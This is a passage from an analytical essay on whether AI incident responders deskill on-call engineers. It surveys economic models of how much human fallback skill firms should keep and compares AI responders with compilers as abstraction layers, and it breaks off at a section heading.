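Anthropic's *Claude on call* gives a good example of the practice engineers are losing. An engineer got a message at ten at night saying that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Investigating and fixing this would once have taken an hour. The engineer instead asked Claude, which found that the tests had vanished when somebody switched on a setting that morning. This saved the engineer an unpleasant hour, but it also took away practice at tracing a symptom back to a change.

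In *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, a newsletter from the monitoring company SigNoz, Elizabeth describes how PagerDuty, which sells alerting software, divides incidents into three tiers. AI handles known problems alone and recommends fixes for partly understood ones, while people lead the response to novel failures. Elizabeth asks where engineers who see only the novel failures would have developed the intuition to handle them. She expects those who notice their skills slipping to rely on AI even more.

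Routine incidents may not prepare engineers well for novel ones, however. Bainbridge reported that training people to recognize known faults does not teach them to deal with unknown ones, so she wanted training to focus on general strategies. She also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. An engineer who has restarted a program two hundred times from a written procedure may have learned very little about why it fails. Routine incidents probably build the skill when engineers investigate them, as the Anthropic engineer used to, but much less when they only apply the standard fix.

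In one case, automation made the remaining work easier. In *Automation Should Be Like Iron Man, Not Ultron* (Communications of the ACM), Tom Limoncelli warns that the leftover principle eventually requires "impossibly smart people to do impossibly difficult work". But he also describes one of his teams, which managed hundreds of machines running thousands of virtual machines (simulated computers). After the team automated the repair of broken machines, alerts fell from one or two a day to less than one a week.

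With fewer tasks left, the engineers understood each of them better. The most technical was a recovery procedure that risked losing customers' data to avoid restarting a virtual machine. Once the engineers had time to think about it, they realized that customers cared far more about their data than about a quick restart, and they dropped the procedure. People can therefore redesign a system to remove some of the work that automation leaves behind.

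Limoncelli's engineers had advantages that most users of AI responders lack. They had built the automation themselves, starting with separate tools that they ran by hand. It followed the same method they did, and it paused and requested help when it reached a situation it couldn't handle. They kept learning about the system by improving the tools. A team that buys an AI responder from a vendor gets the same relief from alerts but learns much less about its own system.

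### Lost skill and lost awareness

An engineer who takes over from an AI responder may be out of practice and may also not know what is going on. These problems are easy to confuse because they appear at the same moment, but skill fades over a long period, while an engineer can lose track of an incident within minutes. Bainbridge treated them separately. In plants that people ran by hand, operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Without that time, even an expert has to act on very little information. InfoQ also distinguishes skills that weaken through lack of practice from context that responders miss because the AI did the early investigation.

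Tane answers that the agent will hand over its evidence when it pages someone. This helps with awareness more than a bare alert does, but it does little for skill. Kalache compares studying an AI's explanations to watching Serena Williams play, which teaches a person something about tennis but not how to play it. Bainbridge wondered whether operators would learn less from a display that was too easy to take in, since people remember best what they had to think about.

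The evidence can also mislead. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested different forms of AI help for recognizing patients close to an emergency. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, according to AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*. Reed reports that people did 53% to 67% better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

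The harm from bad advice was nearly twice the gain from good advice. By a rough calculation, if every case mattered equally, the AI would still help on average as long as it misled people this badly in fewer than about a third of cases. That is reassuring for routine incidents, but the average is a poor guide if the AI's rare mistakes happen mostly in the most expensive outages. The study also doesn't show whether experience protects people from bad advice, because nearly all the participants were students.

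In Reed's account, people coped best with a poor AI when it showed them its explanation without a recommendation. This suggests that an AI responder could hand over an incident better by presenting its evidence first and holding back its conclusion until the engineer has formed one. This would take longer, and a tired engineer may well prefer to be told the answer.

Other remedies for lost awareness also take time. Reed suggests automation that can slow down when timing is critical, so that people can catch up. Bainbridge wrote that if an operator must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide the problem until it is out of control. The remedy for lost skill is practice,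 on simulators or the real system. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, and Elizabeth would have people handle some incidents that the AI could have resolved.

A company that chooses the wrong remedy may spend a lot of money and still be unprepared. Regular drills would do little to prevent the incident that Hochstein fears, because even a well-drilled engineer would arrive after agents had changed the system many times. The engineers in Kalache's prediction have the opposite problem, because they could have a complete record of what the agent did and still not know which part was wrong.

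## Economic models of how much human skill to keep

Several recent economic models are about how much a company should spend on drills, manual shifts and incidents worked by hand. They fall between the equilibrium argument and the fallback argument. Fallback skill is an investment that reduces output now and helps when the AI fails, so a company can have too much or too little of it. In these models, skill grows or fades depending on how the company divides work between people and AI, whereas the keep-or-drop condition treated skill as something a company either has or lacks.

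### Capability and reliability in one model

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that divides a task between a worker and an AI over two periods. The amount of work the firm gives the worker in the first period determines the worker's skill in the second.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | The worker's skill: the share of a standard workload they get right without AI |
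| a | The AI's capability, on the same scale, when it functions |
| p | The AI's failure rate: how often it cannot do the work, so the worker must |
| h | The share of the work that the firm sends through the worker instead of leaving it to the AI |
| f | The worker's learning rate |
| g | The worker's forgetting rate |

Suppose the AI gets 90% of its work right when it functions, and an engineer working alone gets 60% right. Involving the engineer while the AI functions lowers the result from 90% towards 60%. When the AI fails, the engineer works alone and the result is 60%. A firm that cared only about the current period would never involve this engineer while the AI functions. A firm that also cares about the next period may accept worse results now, because a better-trained engineer will get more right the next time the AI fails.

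If workers cannot change jobs, the best amount of practice falls when the AI is expected to become more reliable, but stays the same when it is expected to become more capable. Capability has no effect in this case because it raises output only while the AI is working, and the engineer's skill earns the firm money only when the AI fails.

Singh and colleagues consider failures that somebody notices, such as an AI outage or an answer that fails a check. They leave out silent failures, in which the AI gives a wrong result with no sign of error.

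### How much work it takes to keep a skill

In the model, workers forget when the AI does the work for them and learn when they are involved. Forgetting over one period is

g × (1 − h) × (1 − p) × (a − s),

and learning is

f × h × p × (1 − p) × (a − s).

Skill holds steady when the two are equal. The last two factors appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves f × h × p = g × (1 − h), and so

h = g / (f × p + g).

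With the invented values f = 1 and g = 0.1, people must work 33% of all cases to keep their skill if the AI fails on 20% of cases. If it fails on 1%, they must work 91%, because each case they work is much less likely to teach them anything. The firm then loses most of the benefit of having the AI.

This result depends on the assumption that people learn only from AI failures. Singh and colleagues also try versions in which people learn from ordinary cases. In the last column of the table, every case a person works, whether or not the AI fails, adds a tenth of what they would learn from a failure.

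| AI failure rate (p) | Share people must work if only failures teach | Share if every case also teaches a little |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 25% |
| 5% | 67% | 40% |
| 1% | 91% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 50% |

Even this small amount of extra learning stops the required share from climbing towards 100%. If people learned at the full rate from checking correct output, they would need to work only 9% of cases however reliable the AI was. The share of cases engineers need to work therefore depends heavily on whether they learn anything from reading a correct diagnosis. Kalache's comparison with watching Serena Williams suggests that they learn a little.

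The learning formula oddly assumes that workers learn from the AI's failures only in proportion to h, even though they handle every failure whatever the firm chooses. If they learned from every failure, they would need no extra practice at a failure rate of 20%. At 1%, they would still have to work about 90% of cases, so this assumption matters less as the AI improves.

The ratio of forgetting to learning matters much more. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, uses the same formula with values meant to fit real occupations. Radiologists would have to work 92% of cases if their AI fails on 10%, and software developers 75% if theirs fails on 30%. These figures imply that people forget about as fast as they learn, a ratio ten times the one in the table. The ratio is 0.6 in one of Singh and colleagues' numerical examples and 0.003 in another. At a failure rate of 1%, people would have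 to work 98% of cases in the first example and 24% in the second.

Without job changes, the firm becomes less willing to pay for practice as the amount required rises. Both arguments are therefore right about a firm with a very reliable AI. Such a firm will usually let skill decline and then be badly prepared for the remaining failures.

### Which engineers should practise

In the model, a firm whose workers cannot leave chooses a target level of skill and gives each worker just enough practice to reach it. The least skilled workers get the most practice because they have the widest gap to close, and people learn in proportion to that gap. Pay also rises faster at higher levels of skill, so improving the least skilled workers adds less to the wage bill.

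This suits an on-call team in one respect, because an outage goes first to whoever is on call, who may be the weakest member. But that person can also wake the team's best engineer, whereas Singh and colleagues assume that workers never help each other. They also assume that anyone at least as good as the AI loses no skill, which excludes the veterans Bainbridge worried about, whose skill fades while they watch the machine.

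Letting workers change jobs can reverse the result. Suppose two firms pay the same wages and workers prefer the one where they will learn more. Firms can then attract staff by offering practice, which appeals most to workers just below the AI's level because a further gain in skill raises their future pay the most. Involving these workers also reduces output only slightly, since they are nearly as good as the AI. If workers care a lot about learning, a firm may give its practice to the strongest workers still below the AI's level. A more capable AI then increases practice because these workers have more to learn.

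In one numerical example, practice peaks when the AI fails about half the time. Workers learn little from an AI that never fails, and one that fails constantly leaves the firm with too little profit to spend on training. An AI responder that fails on a few percent of incidents is far below that rate, so making it more reliable would reduce practice. The peak depends on the assumption that people learn best from a mixture of successes and failures, and it weakens or disappears if they learn from only one of these.

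### A better checker and a weaker reserve

In Singh and colleagues' model without job changes, skill is useful only when the AI fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) studies work in which skill is always useful. Engineers review changes to an important software service with help from an automated checker, and both contribute evidence about whether a change contains an error.

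The company chooses how much practice and training to pay for, knowing that skill fades and that the checker will sometimes be down. Gan and Gan compare three checkers that differ only in how much evidence they provide. The periods have no fixed length.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | One period later | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
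|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The company with the strongest checker catches nearly every error until the checker fails, and then misses almost four in five. This happens even though its managers foresee the loss of skill and the company bears the full cost of every error.

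They choose this because evidence has diminishing returns. Gan and Gan measure evidence in units that add up: 0.25 that anybody has, plus the engineers' skill s (no longer on a scale from 0 to 1), plus the checker's contribution v. If engineers may wrongly reject 5% of good changes, the share of errors they catch is

Φ(√(0.25 + s + v) − 1.645),

where Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal curve. With the weakest checker (v = 2.25), raising s from 0 to 1 lifts detection from 47% to 59%. With the strongest (v = 16), the same training lifts it from 99.1% to 99.4%. The training is just as useful as before when the checker is down, but it has lost nearly all its value on ordinary days, so the company buys less of it.

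This holds when the company tolerates false alarms on more than about 2.3% of good changes. Under a stricter limit, a weak checker and a skilled engineer can make each other more valuable.

The gap between the strongest and weakest checkers shrinks from more than 53 percentage points to 39 after one period and 6 after ten, because the company starts retraining at once. Retraining helps somewhat if a vendor goes out of business and the checker is gone for months, but not in a three-hour outage, which will end before anyone has retrained.

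Gan and Gan's "reserve" calculation covers the wait for training to take effect. Suppose the team needs a skill of 1 throughout an interruption, loses 10% of its skill each period, and new training first helps four periods after the interruption starts. The skill it starts with must survive three rounds of loss, so the team needs

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372.

A team that starts with a skill level of exactly 1 will be down to 0.729 by the fourth decision. In general, if a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods to help, the starting level must be the required level divided by q to the power L − 1. Training already under way reduces the starting level needed, as does any skill engineers regain by working through the interruption.

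On average, the strongest checker is still the best one to have. Over a long simulated history, the company that uses it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the company with the weakest checker. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. Requiring engineers to always be able to catch at least half of errors unaided would raise costs by about 15% for the company with the strongest checker. A company could also be more cautious when its checker is down. The company with the strongest checker would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of an interruption, without extra training, if it accepted false alarms on 20% of good changes instead of 5%. For a software team, this would mean holding back most doubtful releases until the checker returned.

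### Paying people to check work that is nearly always right

Skilled engineers also need a reason to check carefully. Suppose a company pays a reviewer a bonus for every correct result, and careful checking catches every error but costs the reviewer $10 worth of effort. Checking changes the result only when the AI is wrong, so if the AI fails on a fraction p of cases, checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by p. The bonus must be at least $10 / p to make checking worthwhile, which is $100 if the AI fails on 10% of cases, $1,000 at 1% and $10,000 at 0.1%. Because almost every result is correct, the company pays this bonus almost every time.

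Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this problem the "human-AI contracting paradox" in 2025. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says a sensible manager may respond by delaying better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. It also suggests AI that is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others, so that people know where to look.

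Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, it must grow at least as fast as 1/p to keep people trying. More complicated rules can slow the growth, but as long as pay depends only on correct results, the amount needed has no upper limit as p approaches zero.

Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors. If 5% of cases contain a deliberate mistake and the reviewer earns $200 for correcting each one, careful checking earns an average of $10 a case whether the AI fails on 10% of cases or 0.1%. Planted errors may also preserve skill. If people learn as much from them as from real failures, the planted error rate adds to p in the formula for h. At a real failure rate of 1%, this lowers the share of cases people must work from 91% to about 63%.

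This works only if reviewers cannot tell the planted errors from real ones, which is hard to arrange in incident response. Planting a false diagnosis in a live outage would prolong the outage, and engineers who replay an old incident know it is an exercise. Engineers also earn salaries rather than a bonus for each review, and have their own reasons to avoid approving a bad fix during an outage. The paradox probably applies more strongly to routine approvals, where a mistake may never have consequences for the person who made it.

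### Who pays for training and who benefits

Companies may also train too little because others get part of the benefit. Singh and colleagues start from economist Gary Becker's 1962 argument that a firm gains nothing from teaching workers skills they can use anywhere, because it must then pay them what they could earn elsewhere. In one of their examples, one of two identical firms trains its workers fully and the other trains nobody. Workers later move between the firms, and the firm that trained nobody earns 7.732 per worker, while the firm that trained its workers earns 7.465. The AI in this example fails on 72% of cases at first and 48% later, so the example shows what can happen but is not a forecast for reliable AI.

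Becker made an exception for skills that are useful at only one firm, arguing that the firm and the worker share the cost of teaching them. Much of incident response is specific to one firm. Knowing why Anthropic's graphs mislead people, for example, is of little use to a rival. But a rival would gain a lot from hiring someone who is good at tracing faults in any system, so on this reasoning companies would neglect general troubleshooting first.

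Customers also bear part of the harm from an outage. In Gan and Gan's example with the middle checker, a company that bears 30% of the harm from its errors keeps a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46. When the checker first fails, the company's engineers catch 23% of errors instead of 50%. Making companies liable for more of the harm would lead them to keep more skill.

The shared knowledge that everyone learns from may shrink too. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, people who work something out for themselves add to a common stock of knowledge that makes other people's efforts more productive. Accurate AI advice gives them less reason to do this. Beyond some level of accuracy, the common stock can eventually vanish even though everyone still gets good advice, so society may be best off with AI that is less accurate than it could be. A possible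 example is Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site where programmers used to explain faults to each other. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) reports that the site received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its 2014 peak and about 1,400 in July 2026, though the decline began before language models.

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a manager who decides over time how heavily a worker should use AI. Some of the AI's benefit is the same for everyone, and some depends on the worker's expertise, which fades with heavy use. Even a fully informed manager may choose to let the skill fade, preferring the early gains to a more productive worker later. Caosun and Aral call this loss a trap when the manager's incentives favour the short run. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, similarly find that more AI assistance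 helps a worker of any given skill but can lower total output in the long run by making workers less skilled.

Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff, and finds that the losses come late. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it runs short of senior staff. The loss is 1.5% of its work by 2035 and 9% by 2050. These dates depend on how fast experts' corrections become training data for the AI, which Catrinescu calls the model's least identified parameter. The delay is more believable than the dates, because a firm can rely on its existing experts for years after it stops developing new ones.

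### Two stable outcomes

The equilibrium argument depends on the assumption that skill settles at the right level. In two models from late 2026, skill can settle at either of two levels, which makes that assumption doubtful.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which people either work alone or use AI, and tend to copy whoever is doing better. People who work alone earn in proportion to their skill, up to 1 for an expert. People who use AI earn an amount b that doesn't depend on their skill, minus a penalty that grows as more people produce similar work. Practice raises skill and relying on AI erodes it.

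When few people use AI, those who work without it are experts and have little reason to switch. When nearly everyone uses it, anyone who stops does badly because they have already lost their skill. Both situations can last if the erosion of skill outweighs the penalty by enough. In one example, a population of experts switches to AI when b reaches about 0.925, but switches back only when b falls to about 0.325. Between those values, the outcome depends on where the population started.

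The penalty for similar work has little meaning in incident response, since nobody minds if two engineers fix an outage the same way. But Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, shows that skill erosion alone can keep people dependent on AI. Without the penalty, experts adopt AI only when b exceeds 1, meaning that AI-assisted work is better than expert work. Once everyone relies on AI, they return to working without it only if b falls below 0.32 in one example, or 0.49 if they relearn skills twice as fast. A period of low AI prices can therefore leave people dependent on it even after prices rise again.

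Suppose b is 0.6. Each person would earn 1 in a population of experts and 0.6 in a population of AI users. But an AI user who tried to stop relying on AI would at first earn close to nothing, so low skill can be an equilibrium even though everyone would be better off as experts.

The objection is weaker if the AI is better than the experts (b above 1), because Lambiotte's population of experts then adopts AI and gains from it. The danger comes later, if the AI gets worse or more expensive. The people in both models copy each other without planning ahead, whereas a company can pay for a year of retraining that no engineer would undertake alone. The AI in these models never has an outage, so the models are better evidence about dependence on AI in general than about rare failures.

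### What has a measured value

Most of the numbers in these models are assumptions. Gan and Gan call theirs "illustrative, not estimated". Their checker is down 20% of the time, and if it is down in one period, it has an 88% chance of being down in the next. Few companies would buy an AI responder that was down this often. If downtime were rarer and nothing else changed, the company would have even less reason to train its engineers, and they would do worse when it happened.

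Bauer's failure rates come from published evidence on AI errors, but nobody seems to have measured how quickly on-call engineers learn and forget skills. The closest evidence on forgetting is a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, and Bauer notes that researchers dispute whether AI caused the decline the study found. Frigerio and colleagues, like Lambiotte, chose the inputs to their thresholds to show how their models behave.

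A company could measure some of these things itself. Singh and colleagues suggest estimating p from the cases the AI cannot finish, and s from tasks workers do without AI. To estimate f and g, the company would have to test the same people repeatedly and record how much they had practised between tests.

Gan and Gan work out how large such tests would have to be. A test with 100 faulty changes and 100 good ones would measure the middle company's unaided evidence, about 2.7 units, with a standard error of about 0.8. Its engineers would lose only 0.37 units in a period without practice, too little for one test to detect. A team of eight would need more cases, several rounds of testing, or results pooled with other teams. Most of the faults would have to be planted because real ones are too rare.

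## Whether an AI responder is an abstraction in the way a compiler is

Without such measurements, people who expect the loss of skill to be harmless rely heavily on the precedent of compilers. Programmers once wrote machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. Then they began writing in more readable languages, which compilers translate into machine code. Most programmers today can't read machine code, and very few ever need to.

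A compiler is a successful abstraction layer because people can use it without knowing how the parts beneath it work. Lerner (2026), in *AI is programming's next abstraction. What should we teach?*, presents AI coding as the next layer in a series going back more than seventy years. Lerner has taught programming for over thirty years and reports defining no data structures in about a year of coding with AI, while getting more done with fewer bugs. If an AI responder is the same kind of layer, engineers can forget incident response as safely as they forgot machine code.

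### How programmers came to trust the compiler

John Backus led the IBM team that released the FORTRAN compiler in April 1957. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), he recalls that programmers in 1954 saw their work as a creative art and did not believe a machine could write efficient programs. They had good reason to doubt it, because earlier "automatic programming" systems slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten, and their promoters had credited them with almost human understanding when they were clumsy and full of exceptions. Most of the IBM customers who heard Backus describe FORTRAN were sceptical. For two years, the team kept telling them it would be ready in about six months.

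A compiler could save money, though, because programming and debugging made up as much as three-quarters of the cost of operating a computer. Backus still thought people might reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones, so the team put most of its effort into producing efficient machine code.

FORTRAN's results persuaded people to use it. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus et al., 1957) describes a programmer who wrote a job in four hours, using 47 FORTRAN statements that became about 1,000 machine instructions. Coding it by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging. The first run gave the wrong output, but the programmer traced the mistake to one FORTRAN statement from that output, without inspecting the computer's memory. A year after FORTRAN's release, more than half of 26 computer centres surveyed used it for over half of their problems.

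The early doubts about compilers were about speed. Nobody in Backus's account worried that programmers would lose a skill they might need later, so the sceptics' mistake is only weak evidence against the fallback argument.

The first people to trust the compiler could also read the machine code it produced. In a 1978 talk, *Transcript of Presentation*, Backus recalled that this code was sometimes so strange that the team thought the compiler had made an error, but when they studied the code they found it was correct. Experts therefore used the old skill to check the compiler before other programmers gradually gave the skill up. In *The Humble Programmer*, a 1972 lecture, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra complained that FORTRAN users still relied on printouts of the computer's memory in numeric codes. Today the people who read machine code are mostly specialists, such as those who build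 compilers, write operating systems or look for security holes.

### How often compilers are wrong

Compilers still make mistakes. The most worrying is miscompilation, in which the compiler silently produces a program that does something different from what the programmer wrote. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They gave each program to several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the majority's, that compiler was probably wrong.

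"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, miscompiled a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255.

Later tools found many more. Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, credit one family of these tools with finding over 1,600 bugs, about 550 of them miscompilations. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports another 122 bugs from 72 hours of testing. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, studied LLVM, which many compilers are built on, and found that between July 2024 and September 2026 its developers fixed at least 124 miscompilations that could plausibly affect Rust programs, or about one a week.

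Yet these bugs rarely do any harm. Marcozzi and colleagues examined the effect of 45 known miscompilation bugs on 309 software packages with more than 10 million lines of code. The packages' own tests turned up three failures in total. Tan and colleagues built 13 existing programs with compilers that had known bugs, and again with the bugs fixed. In 447 of 552 comparisons, the two compiled programs were byte-for-byte identical. The rest had the same code or behaved the same way on every input tested.

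Most programs use only the parts of a compiler that a huge number of other programs have already tested. Yang and colleagues warn that people who write operating-system kernels or embedded software can run into compiler bugs quite often. Some of these people are among the few who still read machine code. This fits the equilibrium argument, because the skill has survived where people still need it.

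### Dijkstra's standard

In the same lecture, Dijkstra argued that the aim of abstraction is "to create a new semantic level in which one can be absolutely precise", not to make things vaguer. A FORTRAN programmer who writes A + B knows what this means without knowing where the computer stores either number.

Seemann (2026), in *Is AI the next layer of abstraction?*, applies this standard to AI that writes code. At a minimum, Seemann requires the translation from the higher level to the lower one to be well-defined and deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. AI coding fails both requirements, because no rule defines which code a request in English stands for, and the same request often produces different code the second time. Seemann borrows a distinction from the programmer Rich Hickey, who classes compilers as tools, which are predictable once mastered, and AI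 as automation, which people have to trust. Seemann accepts that AI is an abstraction in the looser sense of anything that lets people do more with less.

Dijkstra's standard is a matter of degree, since even C falls short of it. According to Yang and colleagues, the 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of operation that have no defined meaning and 52 more for which the compiler may choose among several behaviours. But a C programmer can look these up and avoid them, while nobody has a list of the requests an AI will misunderstand.

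Seemann and Lerner discuss AI that writes programs, which resembles a compiler more closely than an AI responder does. A team can test AI-written code before releasing it and then run the same code every day, so it hardly matters that the AI would write it differently next time. An AI responder chooses a new action for each incident and may carry it out on a live system within minutes.

Incident response already has a layer of commands, such as "restart this program" or "undo this release", that have fixed meanings and hide a lot of detail. Google's agents have to use a fixed set of tools like these. An AI responder replaces the engineer who chose between the commands, so it is more like a colleague than another layer. The history of compilers is therefore weaker evidence for trusting an AI responder, though it could still be reliable.

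### When a layer leaks

Even a precisely defined layer can fail to hide what lies beneath it. In *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky proposed that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." An abstraction leaks when people still have to understand the level below it.

Spolsky's main example is TCP, the method computers use to deliver web pages and email. TCP works on top of IP, a simpler method that sends data in small packets and may lose them, damage them or deliver them in the wrong order. TCP checks what arrives, resends missing packets and puts everything in order, so a programmer can usually treat the network as reliable.

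If something cuts the cable, however, resending does not help. If network equipment is overloaded, only some of the packets get through, and TCP still delivers the message, but very slowly. The programmer sees a slow program with nothing wrong in its code, and can explain it only by knowing that packets exist and can get lost.

A second example, closer to everyday incidents, is a database query that requests all the records in which a = b and b = c. Adding the condition a = c cannot change the answer, but on some databases it made the query much faster. Programmers aren't supposed to care how the database finds its answer, but when a query is slow they have to study the steps the database took.

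Compilers sometimes expose the details they are meant to hide, but so rarely that most programmers never learn machine code. Spolsky's conclusion that abstractions save people time working but not time learning was therefore too pessimistic about compilers. How much people need to learn depends on how often an abstraction exposes such details and on who deals with the problems that result.

A good AI responder could let engineers know less about networks, databases and every other layer beneath their service, because it can do work such as tracing a slow program to lost packets. But when the responder fails, those engineers have to diagnose the problems that leak through from all of those layers without it.

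### Five differences

| Property | Compiler | AI responder |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | A published standard defines what most programs mean | Nobody can write down the right diagnosis in advance, but a team can define recovery |
| Same output for the same input | Normally | Not usually, though engineers can achieve it at some cost in speed |
| Stability between versions | A team can keep one version for years | Vendors replace their models often |
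| Faults that developers can reproduce and fix once for everyone | Usually | Rarely |
| Independence from the system it serves | Finishes its work before the program runs | Works during the failure, sometimes on the same network |

A written specification lets people recognize a wrong result without the skill they have lost. The programmer in 1957 could find the mistake just by knowing what the job should print. Similarly, an on-call engineer can tell whether a mitigation worked by checking whether the errors stop. A diagnosis is harder to check. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model identified the cause of one network fault five times out of five, but cited the wrong evidence each time. An engineer who followed that evidence would have looked in the wrong place.

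Giving **the same output for the same input** is the requirement people mention most often, but it probably matters least. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that a model gave 80 different answers when sent the same request 1,000 times with deliberate randomness turned off. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result, and that order depended on how many other requests the server was handling. After engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a batch of requests took 42 seconds with the fix and 26 without it.

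Determinism would not make incident response repeatable, though, because no two incidents give the AI the same input. In the *TriFleetRCA* tests, the researchers turned off the model's random choice of words, but repeats of the same fault still produced different diagnoses because the logs and timing varied slightly.

Better models also vary less. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran diagnostic agents three times on each case. With a weaker model, the agents had mixed results on 32% to 36% of cases, solving them in some runs but not others. With a stronger model, they had mixed results on only 7% or 8%. But consistency doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In the 8,000 runs that *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analyses, agents that behaved consistently were right more often, but some consistently gave the same wrong answer.

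**Stability between versions.** A team that keeps the same compiler also keeps its bugs, but it can find out what they are. Tan and colleagues found that the official tools for one system still included a version of LLVM with a known miscompilation. When a vendor replaces the model behind an AI responder, engineers' sense of when to distrust it may go out of date. They can test the new model on old incidents, as Google does every night with its agents, so the problem is manageable for a company with enough recorded incidents.

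Compiler developers can fix a fault once for everyone. In 1957, FORTRAN users reported bugs by telegram, letter and phone. Backus's team tracked down each bug and sent punched cards with the correction to every computer centre that had the compiler. The process is similar today. As *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) explains, a report of a miscompilation comes with code that reproduces it. A few specialists can therefore keep the skill of reading machine code on behalf of millions of programmers.

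AI responders don't fit this arrangement well. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that engineers need to reproduce a failure before they can find its cause, and the exact conditions of an incident may never return. A model also has no single faulty line to correct. Palcuie's written note stopped Claude from misreading one graph but not others like it. A vendor can train a better model, and all its customers will benefit, but none of them can be sure that the new model won't repeat a particular mistake.

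A compiler can break without affecting programs that are already running. Programmers can go back to an older version or turn off the feature causing the trouble, and they usually have days to do it. An AI responder has to work while the service is failing, and a single network fault may cut off both the AI and the service. The engineer then has to take over the AI's job immediately.

### Trust without a specification

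People depend on many things that lack some of these properties. Networks and disks are unreliable, but engineers build dependable services on them by resending data and keeping several copies. They could treat an AI responder the same way by running several investigations and comparing the results.

How well this works depends on whether the investigations make the same mistakes. Suppose each diagnosis has a 10% chance of being wrong and a team goes with the majority of three. If the mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong at most 2.8% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the agreement makes the wrong answer more convincing. Claude misread Palcuie's graph the same way every time. Using models from different companies might help, but models trained on similar data may share some errors.

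TCP can also detect a missing packet and resend it without harm, while an AI responder can't always detect a failed mitigation and safely retry it. It can with some mitigations, such as a restart. If the alert doesn't clear, the restart has failed, and a second one is often safe. But if the responder deletes data to free up space, nobody can restore it without a backup.

Managers also rely on people who have no specification and who might answer the same question differently on different days. This shows that people can reasonably trust something that is neither well-defined nor deterministic, which is a good reply to Seemann but a weaker one to the fallback argument. When a manager delegates incident response to an engineer, somebody at the company can still do it, and other engineers can usually step in when that person is ill. If every engineer delegates to the same AI, the company may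 have nobody who can. Responsibility doesn't move to the AI either, as Caimito Agile Life's *Software Has Always Moved Up the Stack* (2026) argues about AI coding. People still have to decide what a system should do and answer for the consequences.

A third reply is that ordinary, deterministic software can check an AI's actions before they take effect, as Google's safety system does. Engineers then know precisely what the AI cannot do, which is close to what Dijkstra wanted. The checks can limit the damage from a wrong diagnosis, but they can't produce the right one. They may also block an unusual action that is the only way to fix an outage, and then a human has to judge whether the action is safe.

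### Which differences matter for losing the skill

A hypothetical AI responder helps show which differences between AI responders and compilers matter. It always gives the same output for the same input, has a detailed specification and never changes. But it runs in the same data centre as the service it supports, and its vendor takes a week to deal with any failure. Although it would meet most of Seemann's requirements, the company would still need engineers who could handle an outage without it.

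The second AI responder gives different answers on different days, and its vendor replaces the model every month. But it runs on separate infrastructure, has a backup from another company, and stops when its actions don't help. Experts who know the service can also take over within minutes. Most of the company's engineers could therefore safely forget how to respond to incidents, even though this AI is much less like a compiler in Dijkstra's sense.

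Losing the skill is therefore safest when the AI does not depend on the service, when people can recognize the AI's failures without the lost skill, and when somebody else can handle those failures in time. Programmers usually had all three with compilers. The third is the hardest to arrange for incident response, because the experts would need to know each company's systems. A specification helps mainly by making failures easier to recognize. Stability helps people learn where the AI goes wrong, and determinism makes its faults easier to reproduce, but neither would restore a service while the AI was unreachable.

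## How reliable AI responders are, and how that can be known

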